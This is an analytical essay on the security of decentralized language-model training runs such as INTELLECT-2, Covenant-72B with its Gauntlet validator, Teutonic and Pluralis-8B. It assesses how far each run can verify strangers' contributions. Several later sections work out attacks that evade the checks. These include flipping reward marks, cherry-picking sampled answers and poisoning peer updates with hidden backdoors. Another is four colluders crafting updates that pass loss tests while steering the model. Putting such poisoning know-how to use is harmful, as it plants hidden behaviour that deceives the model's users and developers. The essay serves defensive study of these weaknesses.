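The training cluster read only the files that the validators accepted. If they rejected a file, the worker that submitted it was penalized and evicted from the run.

### Why an answer is easier to check than a gradient

Generating text is slow because a model must produce each token before it can start the next. For every new token, the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory, about 62 gigabytes for INTELLECT-2, although it can use each read for several answers. The validator already has the complete text, so it can process all the tokens together. It does a similar amount of arithmetic but spends far less time moving data, and according to Jaghouar and colleagues it can finish up to 100 times faster than the worker.

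There is no such shortcut for a pseudo-gradient, because each local step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. An equally powerful machine would need the same 38 minutes to recompute one from INTELLECT-1.

With 1% of the run's machine time, an operator could therefore recompute only 1% of the pseudo-gradients, but it could check every answer if each check took a hundredth as long as generating the answer. INTELLECT-2's validators checked a random sample of the submissions and usually finished within a minute. Keeping the records needed for these checks slowed the workers by about 1%.

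Rounding is also less of a problem. It can lead two machines to write different answers to the same question, but a TOPLOC validator reads the worker's answer instead of writing its own.

Mathematical proofs of correct computation would avoid the need for a margin, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic method called zkLLM would need about 23 days to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had produced a 2,000-token answer, and another 18 days to verify the proof.

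A bad answer is also less dangerous than a bad update, because a worker in INTELLECT-2 supplied only some of the examples, and the trusted cluster computed the updates from them. The cluster also limited the size of each update. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this limit to keep training stable, but it would restrict an attacker too.

Because the validators were trusted, their checks would have worked even if most workers had cheated. Extra identities wouldn't have helped a Sybil attacker much, because every answer that passes the checks takes real computation to generate.

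### What could still get through

Ong and colleagues warn that a slightly edited prompt or a lightly retrained model is much harder for TOPLOC to detect than the changes they tested. It also distinguished 8-bit computation from the more precise 16-bit kind by only a small margin, and they didn't test whether it can detect compression of the model's working memory, another way to save money. A worker could also try to build a cheaper model that imitates the large model's last layer, but Ong and colleagues think this is unlikely to work unless the large model is undertrained.

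Such cheats would mostly save the worker money and might do little harm to the model. False marks could do more harm. The workers calculated the marks themselves, and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues describe is whether a mark falls within set limits, so a false 1 would pass.

For each problem, training compares the mark for every answer with the group's average. If four of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, ignoring the length penalty, so the correct answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If the worker swaps all the marks, the average becomes 0.75, and the wrong answers score 0.25 above it and the correct ones 0.75 below. Training then pushes the model equally hard in the wrong direction. One problem is only 1/256 of a batch, so an attacker would have to supply a large share of the answers to do much damage this way. An operator could also prevent it with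 little compute by marking the answers again, at least in mathematics, where marking means comparing two results.

It would be harder to stop a worker from choosing which of the model's answers to submit. The checks fix which problem a worker gets, but the published description doesn't mention fixing the random choices the model makes while it writes. A worker could therefore generate ten answers and submit the one it preferred, such as one with a particular error or habit of style. The correct model would have written that answer, so it should pass every check. The attacker would need about ten times the computation per answer and could only reinforce things the model already sometimes writes. Planting an unusual hidden behaviour would therefore be difficult, though nobody has tested this on INTELLECT-2.

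Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how many files the validators rejected, and they didn't test the whole system against deliberate attackers. Their work shows that strangers can do most of the computation in a reinforcement-learning run, but it doesn't establish what share of the workers could be hostile without ruining the model.

The run also improved the model only slightly. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) announced the result on 11 May. The score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 for QwQ-32B to 78.8, while the score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the heavy reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already undergone, so using volunteers did not necessarily limit the improvement.

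INTELLECT-2 is nevertheless a counterexample to a simple version of the vetting claim. Prime Intellect could open the job that used the most computation without solving Byzantine tolerance for gradients, because it never accepted gradients from strangers. But it did this only after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. Pretraining has no similar job that an operator could hand out, because nearly all the computation goes into the updates themselves.

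### INTELLECT-3 returned to a central cluster

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) presents the third model, which was larger. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open Z.ai model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. They trained it further on worked examples and with reinforcement learning, using up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Epoch AI describes the run as centralized.

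Senghaas and colleagues' introduction to the model emphasises performance and tools that other developers can reuse, but doesn't explain why the company stopped using volunteers. Their technical choices suggest possible reasons. The training method needed entire gradient matrices at once, and one way of collecting them congested even the fast links inside a data centre. That explains why the training machines had to be close together, but not why volunteers couldn't write the answers, since the software still separated that job from training.

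The new tasks may be part of the reason. INTELLECT-2's workers ran the programs the model wrote on their own machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues warned that harder programming tasks would require stronger isolation. INTELLECT-3 trained on software engineering, and the company built its own service to run the programs safely.

Another change would have made answers harder to check. To save time, the software loaded each new version of the model while answers were still in progress, so several versions might generate parts of one answer. A TOPLOC validator would then have to know which version generated which part and keep all of them available. This wouldn't rule out volunteers, and Epoch AI thinks the run's success is a step toward larger decentralized runs. But an operator that trusts all its machines can make optimisations that are awkward for one that has to verify their work.

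### Psyche tried to verify the updates themselves

Nous Research chose the harder problem of pretraining with updates from strangers. In its Psyche network, peers exchange heavily compressed updates at every step. A coordinator program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants, randomly assigns training data, and moves the run from one phase to the next.

The coordinator also randomly appoints some peers as witnesses. Each witness uses a Bloom filter to record which results it has received. This compact table can wrongly list a missing result as present but never the reverse, and Nous Research accepts these occasional errors to save traffic. If too few witnesses report, the run stops training and saves the model before continuing. Nous says witnesses also verify correctness, but the mechanism it describes only shows whether a result arrived.

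Nous proposes checking results by giving two peers the same data and comparing what they send. The results won't match exactly, partly because of rounding. The peers' copies of the model also differ slightly, since they exchange only compressed updates and never fully synchronise. Nous wants to measure how much honest peers normally differ and treat anything outside that range as suspicious.

It combines three measures because an attacker could fool any one of them. The Jaccard index compares which parts of the update two peers chose to send. If one sends positions 3, 8, 15 and 20 and the other sends 3, 8, 15 and 27, they share three of the five distinct positions, so the index is 0.6. But an attacker could send the right items in the wrong order without changing the index. The Hamming distance counts differences at each position, which exposes the reordering, and the Manhattan distance adds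 up the sizes of the differences.

As with any margin for rounding errors, the limits are hard to set. Nous says researchers still need to measure how much influence an attacker could gain by staying within them. It has a theoretical model for verification but calls a practical implementation "still an open problem".

One of Psyche's compression settings may provide some protection against attackers, although Nous introduced it to save bandwidth and doesn't present it as a defence. Each peer sends only the sign of each number, because Nous found that the sizes added almost no useful information. An attacker therefore can't outweigh the honest peers by sending a huge number. The setting doesn't protect against attackers who are numerous, or who flip signs where honest peers disagree.

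The first model on Psyche was Consilience, with 40 billion parameters and a planned 20 trillion training tokens. Nous said that Psyche would begin as a permissioned test network and become fully decentralized later. It gave no reason for the restriction, but the most likely one is the lack of a verification method, which makes Psyche better evidence for the vetting claim than INTELLECT-1.

When Lidin and colleagues described Consilience in March 2026, the run was still in progress and limited to whitelisted participants. They compared a version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the original plan, with Covenant-72B, which scored higher on every benchmark they used. Nous Research now invites visitors to its website to contribute computing power to live runs, but does not say there which runs accept strangers or whether anyone verifies their updates.

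## Covenant-72B, where anyone could submit updates and a validator chose among them

Covenant AI, a startup originally named Templar, pretrained a large model, Covenant-72B, on pseudo-gradients that anyone could submit. Neither Prime Intellect nor Nous Research had done this. Covenant AI used its scoring system, Gauntlet, to choose which updates to include. It did not recompute the updates or combine them by a rule with a proven limit on attackers. The run is the strongest evidence against the vetting claim, provided that Gauntlet kept out the attacks that matter.

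### How Gauntlet chooses among updates

Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in tokens for AI work. Bittensor consists of separate markets, called subnets, each with its own task and its own way of scoring the work. On Covenant AI's subnet, the task was to improve a shared model. In the version that Lidin and colleagues described in 2025, a round works as follows:

1. Each peer trains on text that the system assigns to it, plus any other text it likes. It uploads a compressed pseudo-gradient to online storage during a short window at the end of the round.
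2. The validator runs cheap checks on many peers. It looks for late, missing or wrongly formatted uploads, and compares a few of each peer's parameters with its own to see whether the peer has fallen behind.
3. For a few randomly chosen peers, the validator measures the model's loss on a small random sample of text, applies the peer's update, and measures the loss again.
4. The validator repeats this test on the text it assigned to that peer.
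5. The validator ranks the tested peers by their results on the random sample and adjusts each peer's long-term rating.
6. The validator combines the rating with the peer's record in the other checks and publishes a list of the top peers.
7. All peers download the updates on the list, scale them to a common size, average them and apply the result.

The loss test in the third step is a subtraction:

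LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the loss, θ the current model, D the sample of text and Δ the peer's update. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.498 after it, the peer scores 0.002. The step size β is smaller than the one used in training because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many, so a full step could raise the loss even if the update is useful.

These scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a peer that keeps doing the same thing. The order of the peers within a round is more reliable, so the validator feeds it into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's rating builds up over many rounds.

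The validator assigns text to each peer to catch those that copy someone else's upload or register twice and submit the same work. A copied update can lower the loss, but it shouldn't help more on the copier's assigned text than on random text. The validator records +1 when an update helps more on the assigned text and −1 otherwise, and keeps a running average, μ. A copier's update helps more on the assigned text about half the time, so its μ drifts towards 0, while a peer whose updates do so 90% of the time approaches 0.8. The final score is μ times the rating, so a copier ends up near zero however good its rating is. The validator also multiplies μ by 0.75 each time a peer fails one of the checks that need little compute, so five failures in a row cut μ to less than a quarter of its value.

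Gauntlet pays each peer in proportion to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score. If doubling a peer's hardware doubled that gap, one peer with two machines would earn twice as much as two peers with one machine each (4 units instead of 2). This gives people who want tokens a reason not to split their machines among many identities, but someone who wants to damage the model may not care about the lost income.

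Lidin and colleagues consider it an advantage that Gauntlet doesn't check how a peer produced its update. An exact check would reject a peer that had found a better way to train, while Gauntlet rewards it.

### The first test, with 1.2 billion parameters

The 2025 test lasted 20,000 rounds and counted the top 15 peers in each. Lidin and colleagues gave participants a basic training script, which they could modify, that processed about 400,000 tokens per round. For comparison, the team trained a model of the same size conventionally, using 15 workers and 120 billion tokens.

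The two models performed almost equally well. Both scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings for short passages, and they were within half a point on two other benchmarks. The open run learned faster per round in the first half, which suggests that some peers had processed extra text or tuned their settings. Lidin and colleagues estimate that the peers used between 100 and 200 billion tokens in total, so the open run may have needed more data to reach the same result.

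The validators could run the loss test on only five peers per round, so most of the 15 updates that counted entered the model because of the peer's earlier results. A peer could behave well until it had a high rating, then send something harmful and keep its place until its next test. The checks that need little compute covered all the top peers in every round, but they only catch peers that are late, out of sync or using the wrong format.

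To limit the damage from one such update, the software scaled all updates to the same length before averaging them, then kept only the sign of each number in the average. Lidin and colleagues say the scaling greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine peers, but give no figures. Their simulations included a peer that trained on twice as much text as the others and one that had fallen three rounds behind. Gauntlet rated both correctly, but neither peer was an attacker.

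### The 72-billion-parameter run

Covenant AI began the larger run on 12 September 2025. Over about 6,190 rounds, the peers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The token count is an estimate because peers sent only pseudo-gradients and could speed up their own training, as Covenant AI's progress report *Checkpoint-One* explains.

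In each round, the peers trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for an average of 70 seconds, so their chips were training about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's chips were training about 82% of the time. The improvement came from SparseLoCo, a method that sends only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. A peer saves what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's update.

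Lidin and colleagues report the 70 seconds for connections limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the updates. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The download time would be much closer to 70 seconds if the limits applied to each of a peer's eight chips, in which case peers needed a connection several times faster than the quoted speeds suggest.

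Anyone could register, but staying in was difficult. Each participant needed eight B200 chips, and Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, warns that participants who run only the default code will lose their registration. Some of the same researchers are working on the hardware barrier. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for several weaker participants to hold one copy of the model together, each with one pipeline stage. The experiments found little loss of quality, but such a group would be vulnerable to a single bad member, as pipeline training generally is.

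On average, 24.4 peers were active in each round, and updates from 16.9 of them counted, out of a maximum of 20. An average round left out seven or eight active peers while about three places were empty, so Gauntlet must have been rejecting work, not just reaching its limit. Lidin and colleagues say that the excluded peers failed checks or sent low-quality or apparently copied updates, but don't say how many were excluded for each reason.

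At least 70 identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, as their earlier paper warned, so there could have been fewer than 70 independent participants. For the same reason, outsiders cannot know whether one party controlled a large share of the places.

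The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B had scored only 62.5% before training on its last 14 billion tokens, a higher-quality mixture with many instruction examples. The finished model beat LLaMA-2-70B on only one of the six other benchmarks. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models differ in data and training recipe. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, thought people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

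Neither paper reports how much computation validation took, although a rough calculation suggests it could have been small. Testing one peer requires measuring the loss four times, on each of two samples of text before and after the update. Measuring the loss on a batch takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. If each sample were as large as one of a peer's 30 training batches, the test would take about 4% as much computation as the peer's work in that round, compared with 100% for repeating the work. The validator still needed enough memory to run the whole model. Covenant AI reported that the validator sometimes ran out of memory, and that when it failed, peers could get out of sync with one another.

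This run contradicts the strict form of the vetting claim, that serious pretraining needs approved participants. The operator accepted updates from strangers for about three months and produced a working model far better than those from the whitelisted INTELLECT-1 and Consilience runs. This doesn't show whether the model is safe to rely on.

### What a loss test can miss

Neither paper measures what attacker fraction Gauntlet can tolerate or checks a finished model for hidden behaviour. The run finished despite any attacks by participants, but that doesn't show how hard anyone tried to disrupt it. Peers earned tokens for lowering the loss, so most probably wanted the run to succeed.

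Gauntlet should be fairly good at stopping open sabotage. An update that makes the model worse gets a low score when the validator tests it. Even before that test, a peer in the 72-billion-parameter run couldn't dominate the average by sending huge numbers, because the software scaled updates relative to their median length. But the software then took an ordinary mean of the scaled updates, and the loss test measures quality only on a small sample of normal text.

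A backdoor doesn't affect that quality, and the validator's random sample is very unlikely to contain the attacker's secret cue, so the loss score probably won't reveal the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that existing defences for decentralized learning mostly target Byzantine models rather than backdoors.

Gauntlet lets peers train on extra data, which makes such an attack simpler. A peer can train on its assigned text and mix in poisoned text of its own. Its update should still lower the loss on random text, and lower it more on the assigned text, as the checks require.

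An attacker might need to poison only a small share of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. The effects survived later safety training for three of the four goals: making the model fail on command, changing its stated beliefs, and making it reveal its prompt. The effect of the fourth, making it comply with harmful requests, didn't last as well.

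In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 16.9 peers counted toward each round, so each supplied about 5.9% of the training. One peer could have raised the poisoned share of all the text to 0.1% by poisoning about 1.7% of its own. The comparison with the poisoning experiment is rough, because the experiment used one shared dataset, while a peer's pseudo-gradient is compressed and averaged before it reaches the model. The attacker would also have had to keep its place for the whole run, though the tokens it earned would have covered part of the attack's cost.

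### Four colluders among twenty

Peers that collude can have disproportionate influence. Suppose four of the 20 counted peers collude and pass the checks, and scaling gives every update a length of 1. Cosine similarity measures how closely two updates agree in direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for unrelated ones. Honest peers train on different text, so assume their updates have an average similarity of 0.1, since neither paper reports the real figure.

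The 16 honest updates then contribute the following length to the average:

√(16 + 16 × 15 × 0.1) / 20 = √40 / 20 ≈ 0.32

The first 16 comes from the lengths of the honest updates, and the second term comes from the agreement between them. The honest updates point in different directions, so most of their length cancels out. The four colluders all send the same update, so nothing cancels and they contribute 4/20, or 0.20. They are a fifth of the peers, but they push the model nearly two thirds as far as all the others combined. The honest peers would contribute 0.20, the same as the colluders, if their updates were completely unrelated, and 0.80 if they agreed perfectly.

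The colluders still need to pass the loss test, which they might do under the same assumption. With a similarity of 0.1, about 0.32 of an honest update's length (the square root of 0.1) lies in the direction that honest peers share. The rest comes mostly from the particular text each peer used. If the hidden goal's direction is at right angles to the shared one, a colluder can put the same 0.32 in the shared direction and have √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95, left for the hidden goal. The four would then push the model 0.19 towards the hidden goal while appearing about as useful as everyone else on random text.

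That is close to the most they could achieve. They would have to give up some of the 0.95 to do better on their assigned text, though they would only need to win that comparison more often than they lost it. The hidden goal would also have to leave performance on ordinary text almost unchanged, which may be harder for some goals than others.

A robust average wouldn't easily remove these updates. Each has a similarity of 0.1 with an honest update, the same as two honest updates have with each other, so a rule that looks for outliers wouldn't flag it. The four are suspicious only because they are identical to one another. A validator could look for such groups. The colluders could then add some random variation to each update, but that would weaken their effect on the model.

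### Who still had to be trusted

Lidin and colleagues call the peers "trustless" in the title of their report, meaning that the run didn't depend on the peers' honesty. It still depended on the honesty of the validator with the largest deposit, which again chose the updates to include and kept the saved copies of the model. Covenant AI says the role could instead go to "the most trustworthy one". An attacker who controlled this validator could put their own peers on the list without having to get past Gauntlet.

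Bittensor's defence against dishonest validators mainly protects payments. The network takes a median of the validators' scores, weighted by their deposits (stake), and reduces scores far above that median. This robust aggregation applies to the scores that determine rewards. A single validator chose which updates to include in the model, so no such median protected that choice.

The median also gives little protection if a few people own most of the stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined all 64 active subnets up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. Part of that imbalance arises because validators deposit far more than ordinary peers, but among validators alone the median share was still 66%. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io,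 another decentralized-AI company. Their data end just before Bittensor changed its staking rules and months before the Covenant-72B run began, so they don't show who could have controlled that run.

All updates passed through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Each peer created its own storage space and published the key needed to read it. Peers therefore didn't need to connect to one another directly, and every upload had a reliable timestamp. But in their 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledged that the system was only as reliable as the storage provider. A peer could stay anonymous to the other participants, but Cloudflare presumably had some record of the account.

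Covenant AI also adjusted the training during the run. It gave peers less time for each round when they found ways to train faster, and it made each update to the model smaller when the loss stopped improving. Peers could change their own software, but one that ignored these decisions would soon have been out of sync with the validator and stopped earning. Only one of the four permissions, the right to contribute work, was fully open.

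The report's suggestions for future work include "exploring alternatives to trustless peer participation". Lidin and colleagues don't explain why, and they go on to call open participation a practical path for training large models. The team with the most experience of open pretraining at this scale was therefore considering other arrangements by March 2026, though I wouldn't read this as an admission that Gauntlet had failed.

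### The break with Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor, the network on which it had built everything. He blamed Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder and his co-author on the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare complained that one person controlled a network presented as having no controller. Three people hold the keys needed to approve network upgrades, and Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled this group and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the team's power to moderate its own chat channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure, and visibly selling tokens during conflicts to put pressure on the company.

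Steeves answered the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had no power to suspend payments. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because, he said, they weren't running. He said the sales affected the subnets' payments as anyone's would. They came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted removing Dare's ability to delete posts, but said Dare had been using it to remove honest criticism and that he later restored it. He said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant, and he didn't respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group.

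Covenant AI's conduct also drew criticism. *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit*, an article in the cryptocurrency press, reported that the company sold 37,000 TAO, Bittensor's main token, for about $10.2 million after the announcement. TAO's price fell 15% within two hours. *The Bittensor Schism*, published by TAO Daily, an outlet sympathetic to Bittensor, asked whether Dare was a whistleblower or had abandoned his investors after cashing out.

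The public evidence doesn't settle who was right about the payments or the sales. Even by Steeves's account, a large token holder could reduce a subnet's income by selling, and Steeves could personally restrict what Dare did in a chat channel. Gauntlet had no protection against such a dispute. A training run that depends on token payments can lose its peers if the payments fall, even if no peer is Byzantine.

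Dare said Covenant AI would continue its work elsewhere. OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*, a newsletter from another decentralized-computing project, claims that some people connected to Templar moved there.

### A contest in place of pooled updates

Steeves rebuilt Covenant AI's old subnet within four days under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* quotes him promising a trillion-parameter model. The first model had 0.9 billion parameters, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*.

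Instead of pooling updates, Teutonic held a contest between complete models. A participant downloads the current best model, the "king", trains it further by any method and submits the result. In each duel, an evaluator measures the loss of both models on the same passages of text. The challenger becomes king only if the evaluator is statistically confident that it lowers the average loss by more than 0.0015. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the published description of one winning model, reports that a contest from 2 June to 10 August 2026 involved 2,163 duels and produced 203 new kings.

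The best king had 8.6 billion parameters and reportedly scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. Nobody has independently reproduced that score. The description omits which datasets were used for training and whether anyone checked them for the benchmark questions, so the comparison with Covenant-72B isn't reliable yet.

The contest doesn't average updates, so Byzantine peers can't corrupt an average. Open sabotage is almost impossible, because a worse model loses the duel. But a backdoored model with a slightly lower loss replaces the whole current model, and every later challenger starts from it. In Covenant-72B, the other peers' updates would at least have diluted the attack. Each challenger must also train the entire model alone. Participants can build on one another's results, but they can't pool their machines to train a model too large for any one participant. Such pooling was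 the original reason for decentralized training.

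## Pluralis-8B, where the company kept the critical roles

Peers in Covenant-72B and Teutonic had to be able to train an entire model. Pluralis Research, which developed SENTINEL, lets much smaller machines take part by giving each only a few layers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's training system and the public run that produced Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Volunteers could join with a single gaming graphics card, but Pluralis ran the first and last layers, the averaging and the admissions itself.

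### How Agora splits a model

Agora splits the model's 32 transformer blocks (the repeating groups of layers in a language model) into seven pipeline stages. The first stage, the head, has six blocks, and each of the five body stages has four. The tail has the last six and calculates the loss. A worker is a machine with one GPU that holds a copy of one stage. For most of the run, each body stage had about 15 workers.

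Workers in different stages don't send data to each other directly. Programs called trainers, which hold no part of the model and don't need a GPU, carry it between them:

1. A trainer sends a sequence of text to a worker in the head.
2. The worker runs its layers and returns the activations. The trainer passes them to a worker in the next stage, and so on. Faster workers get more of the work.
3. When the tail has calculated the loss, the trainer carries the gradients back through the same workers in reverse order.
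4. Once a stage has processed 2,048 sequences, each of its workers updates its own copy of the layers.

The copies of a stage drift apart because their workers train on different text. Every 20 steps, the workers in each stage average a different 5% of their parameters, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. Training continues during the averaging. Agora also restricts the layers' output so that the activations take up about a hundredth of the usual space. Without this, sending the activations for one sequence over a 200-megabit connection would take more than three seconds at every stage boundary.

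### Forty days with volunteers

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and covered 500 billion tokens. It used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixteenth of the computation used to train Covenant-72B. Pluralis trained the model on its own machines for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, then let volunteers join. 176 operators contributed 330 nodes, more than half of them with RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. These nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting each return separately. Training speed held steady apart from two temporary drops.

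Avraham and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing tokens processed per second by the combined rated speed of all the GPUs. By this measure, the run was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100 data-centre chips training a Llama model of similar size. The figure excludes the roughly 745 trainers that supplied the GPUs with data.

Pluralis-8B's loss stayed slightly above that of a centrally trained comparison model, which Pluralis ran for only 27,000 steps. That model used the same compression and averaging methods, so the comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines but not that of the methods.

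Pluralis calls the run permissionless, and it did not choose contributors by name. But each machine needed at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a fast connection, and the run admitted only about 60 contributors at a time. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 404 never got in, mostly because the run was full. The others typically waited several hours to join.

Volunteers probably supplied less than half of the run's computing power. Pluralis ran eight workers in the head, 16 in the tail and four in each body stage, for a total of 44. Its head and tail machines were each rated at about 504 trillion operations per second. If its other workers were the same type, Pluralis provided about 56% of the total capacity during the fastest part of the run.

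### The roles closed to volunteers

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Volunteers could hold only body stages. Pluralis evidently ran the trainers as well, since it stopped and restarted them in large groups when they needed new text.

Only Pluralis machines could act as reducers, which collect the workers' parameters and calculate the averages. In the company's previous public run, Node-0, which trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, the workers in each stage divided the averaging among themselves. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that failures were frequent and that some nodes averaged with only 10% of their peers. If a reducer disappears, every worker in the stage misses part of the average, whereas the loss of an ordinary worker removes only one contribution.

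Pluralis attributes these restrictions mostly to reliability. It put the reducers, the head and the tail on machines with fast, stable connections. Avraham and colleagues suggest that volunteers could run the head in future because compression has made it lighter. Better defences against attackers would not have made home connections reliable enough for these roles.

The restrictions still provide some security. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, any peer may have to combine updates, so the others need a way to catch a false total. Trusted reducers remove that problem, but workers can still send them false updates. Agora's reducers calculate a weighted mean, which a single worker can shift by any amount.

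A worker could also gain influence by overstating how many sequences it has processed, since that number determines its weight in the average and, in the published algorithm, each worker counts its own. If 15 workers have each processed 100 sequences and another falsely claims 1,500, that worker's parameters make up half of the average. Each reducer receives every worker's values for the parameters it handles, so it could use a median or clip extreme values, but Avraham and colleagues don't report doing either.

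### What the software check can prove

Every newcomer had to apply to the Authorizer, a server that Pluralis controlled. The Authorizer could test whether a machine had enough memory and bandwidth and whether other peers could reach it. It also required the machine to log in, so that Pluralis could ban misbehaving accounts. It checked that the machine was running an unmodified copy of the official program, then assigned it to a stage and gave it a short-lived signed credential. Other peers could verify the signature themselves, and Pluralis could expel a machine by refusing to renew its credential.

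The credential proves that the Authorizer admitted the holder of a particular cryptographic key, not that the holder calculates honestly. Pluralis relies on the software check for that, since the official program would do the assigned work. Avraham and colleagues don't explain how the check works, a serious omission because the volunteer controls the machine. If the program reports its own fingerprint, a modified version can report the official program's fingerprint. If the check happens only at admission, the volunteer can replace the program afterwards. The volunteer could also leave the program unchanged and alter other software it depends on.

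A stronger method is remote attestation, in which a security chip signs a record of the software a machine is running. Avraham and colleagues don't mention using it. They say that after admitting a node, Pluralis had no direct way to "confirm that it is doing the work it was admitted to do". The company could only monitor the figures that nodes reported and the messages they used to coordinate.

Node-0 also checked the integrity of the program. Snewin calls this "a weak form of verification" and says that Pluralis should eventually add Byzantine-tolerant training and checks at each stage, or something similar. Avraham and colleagues don't report either for Pluralis-8B. Their figures on rejected requests include modified programs among minor causes that together account for less than 0.5%, but don't show how many modified programs got in.

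Other safeguards depend on the volunteer's honesty. The official program shuts itself down if its gradients contain invalid numbers or if it misses two of three consecutive averaging rounds. This protects the run from an honest volunteer's broken machine, but someone who rewrites the program can remove the shutdown rule.

The average excluded newcomers' parameters for their first 500 steps, about seven hours. This delay resembles the probation that Gorbunov and colleagues proposed, but it was meant to let a newcomer's outdated copy of the stage catch up, and nobody recomputed the newcomer's work. During the last 100 of those steps, the newcomer's activations were already reaching other workers.

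### Tests with failing peers but no lying ones

Pluralis extensively tested training on unreliable machines, using a model of about one billion parameters split into four stages. In one experiment, it slowed some connections until the busiest worker in a stage processed about ten times as much as the slowest, and the loss still generally followed that of a run with identical machines. When Pluralis added 36 workers with poor connections, seven failed repeatedly and shut themselves down, and learning slowed only until they were gone.

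In another experiment, workers stopped responding or disconnected while sending or receiving parameters. Some failed in every round without being removed. Learning slowed most when fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed the averaging, and it recovered after the faulty workers left. With 16 workers, that threshold allows two failures per round but not three. The 85% figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a single run in which the failures changed over time.

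All the simulated failures involved missing or late data, never false data. A worker that disconnects only drops out of the mean, but one that sends false data can move the mean anywhere. The 85% limit therefore doesn't mean that the run could tolerate 15% of its workers being attackers.

Snewin notes that random gradients take less work to produce than correct ones, so a dishonest worker might send those instead. Because Agora's trainers give more work to machines that answer quickly, such a worker might also receive more of the training data than an honest one. If one worker in a stage of 16 answered three times as fast as each of the others, it would process about 17% of the stage's data, compared with about 6% if all 16 were equally fast.

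### How much damage one stage can do

Lu, Dai and colleagues studied what happens when the holder of one stage tampers with the data it passes on (*Position*, 2024; an earlier version appeared in 2023 as *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*). They split existing language models across six machines, fine-tuned them, and measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

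A 350-million-parameter model normally reached a perplexity of 30 on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose to 52 when one stage often altered the activations, and to 2,128 when it often altered the gradients. Less frequent tampering sometimes did no visible harm, and several attacked models scored better than the normal one. Lu and colleagues suggest that the normal models had overfitted, or learned their training text too closely. The comparisons therefore don't measure the damage exactly, but the largest increases are too big for overfitting to explain.

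With many workers in each stage, an attacker handles only part of the data, but the risk adds up along the pipeline. Suppose one of 16 workers in each of Agora's five body stages is hostile and the trainers distribute work evenly. The chance that a sequence avoids all of them is

(15/16)⁵ ≈ 0.72

Hostile workers would therefore handle 28% of the sequences, although they make up only 6% of the workers in those stages. The honest workers that process the same sequences would then calculate their updates from corrupted data.

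To catch a dishonest stage, Lu and colleagues propose giving each machine a copy of the previous stage's layers. The machine receives the previous stage's input and output, repeats the calculation and compares the results. It also receives the original input from the machine two stages back, so the previous stage can't invent an input that fits a false output.

If the results differ, the machine raises an alarm, but a malicious machine could raise a false one. Lu and colleagues therefore send all data through a trusted central server, which narrows the source of the problem to two neighbouring stages. The run skips both stages for that step instead of restarting it.

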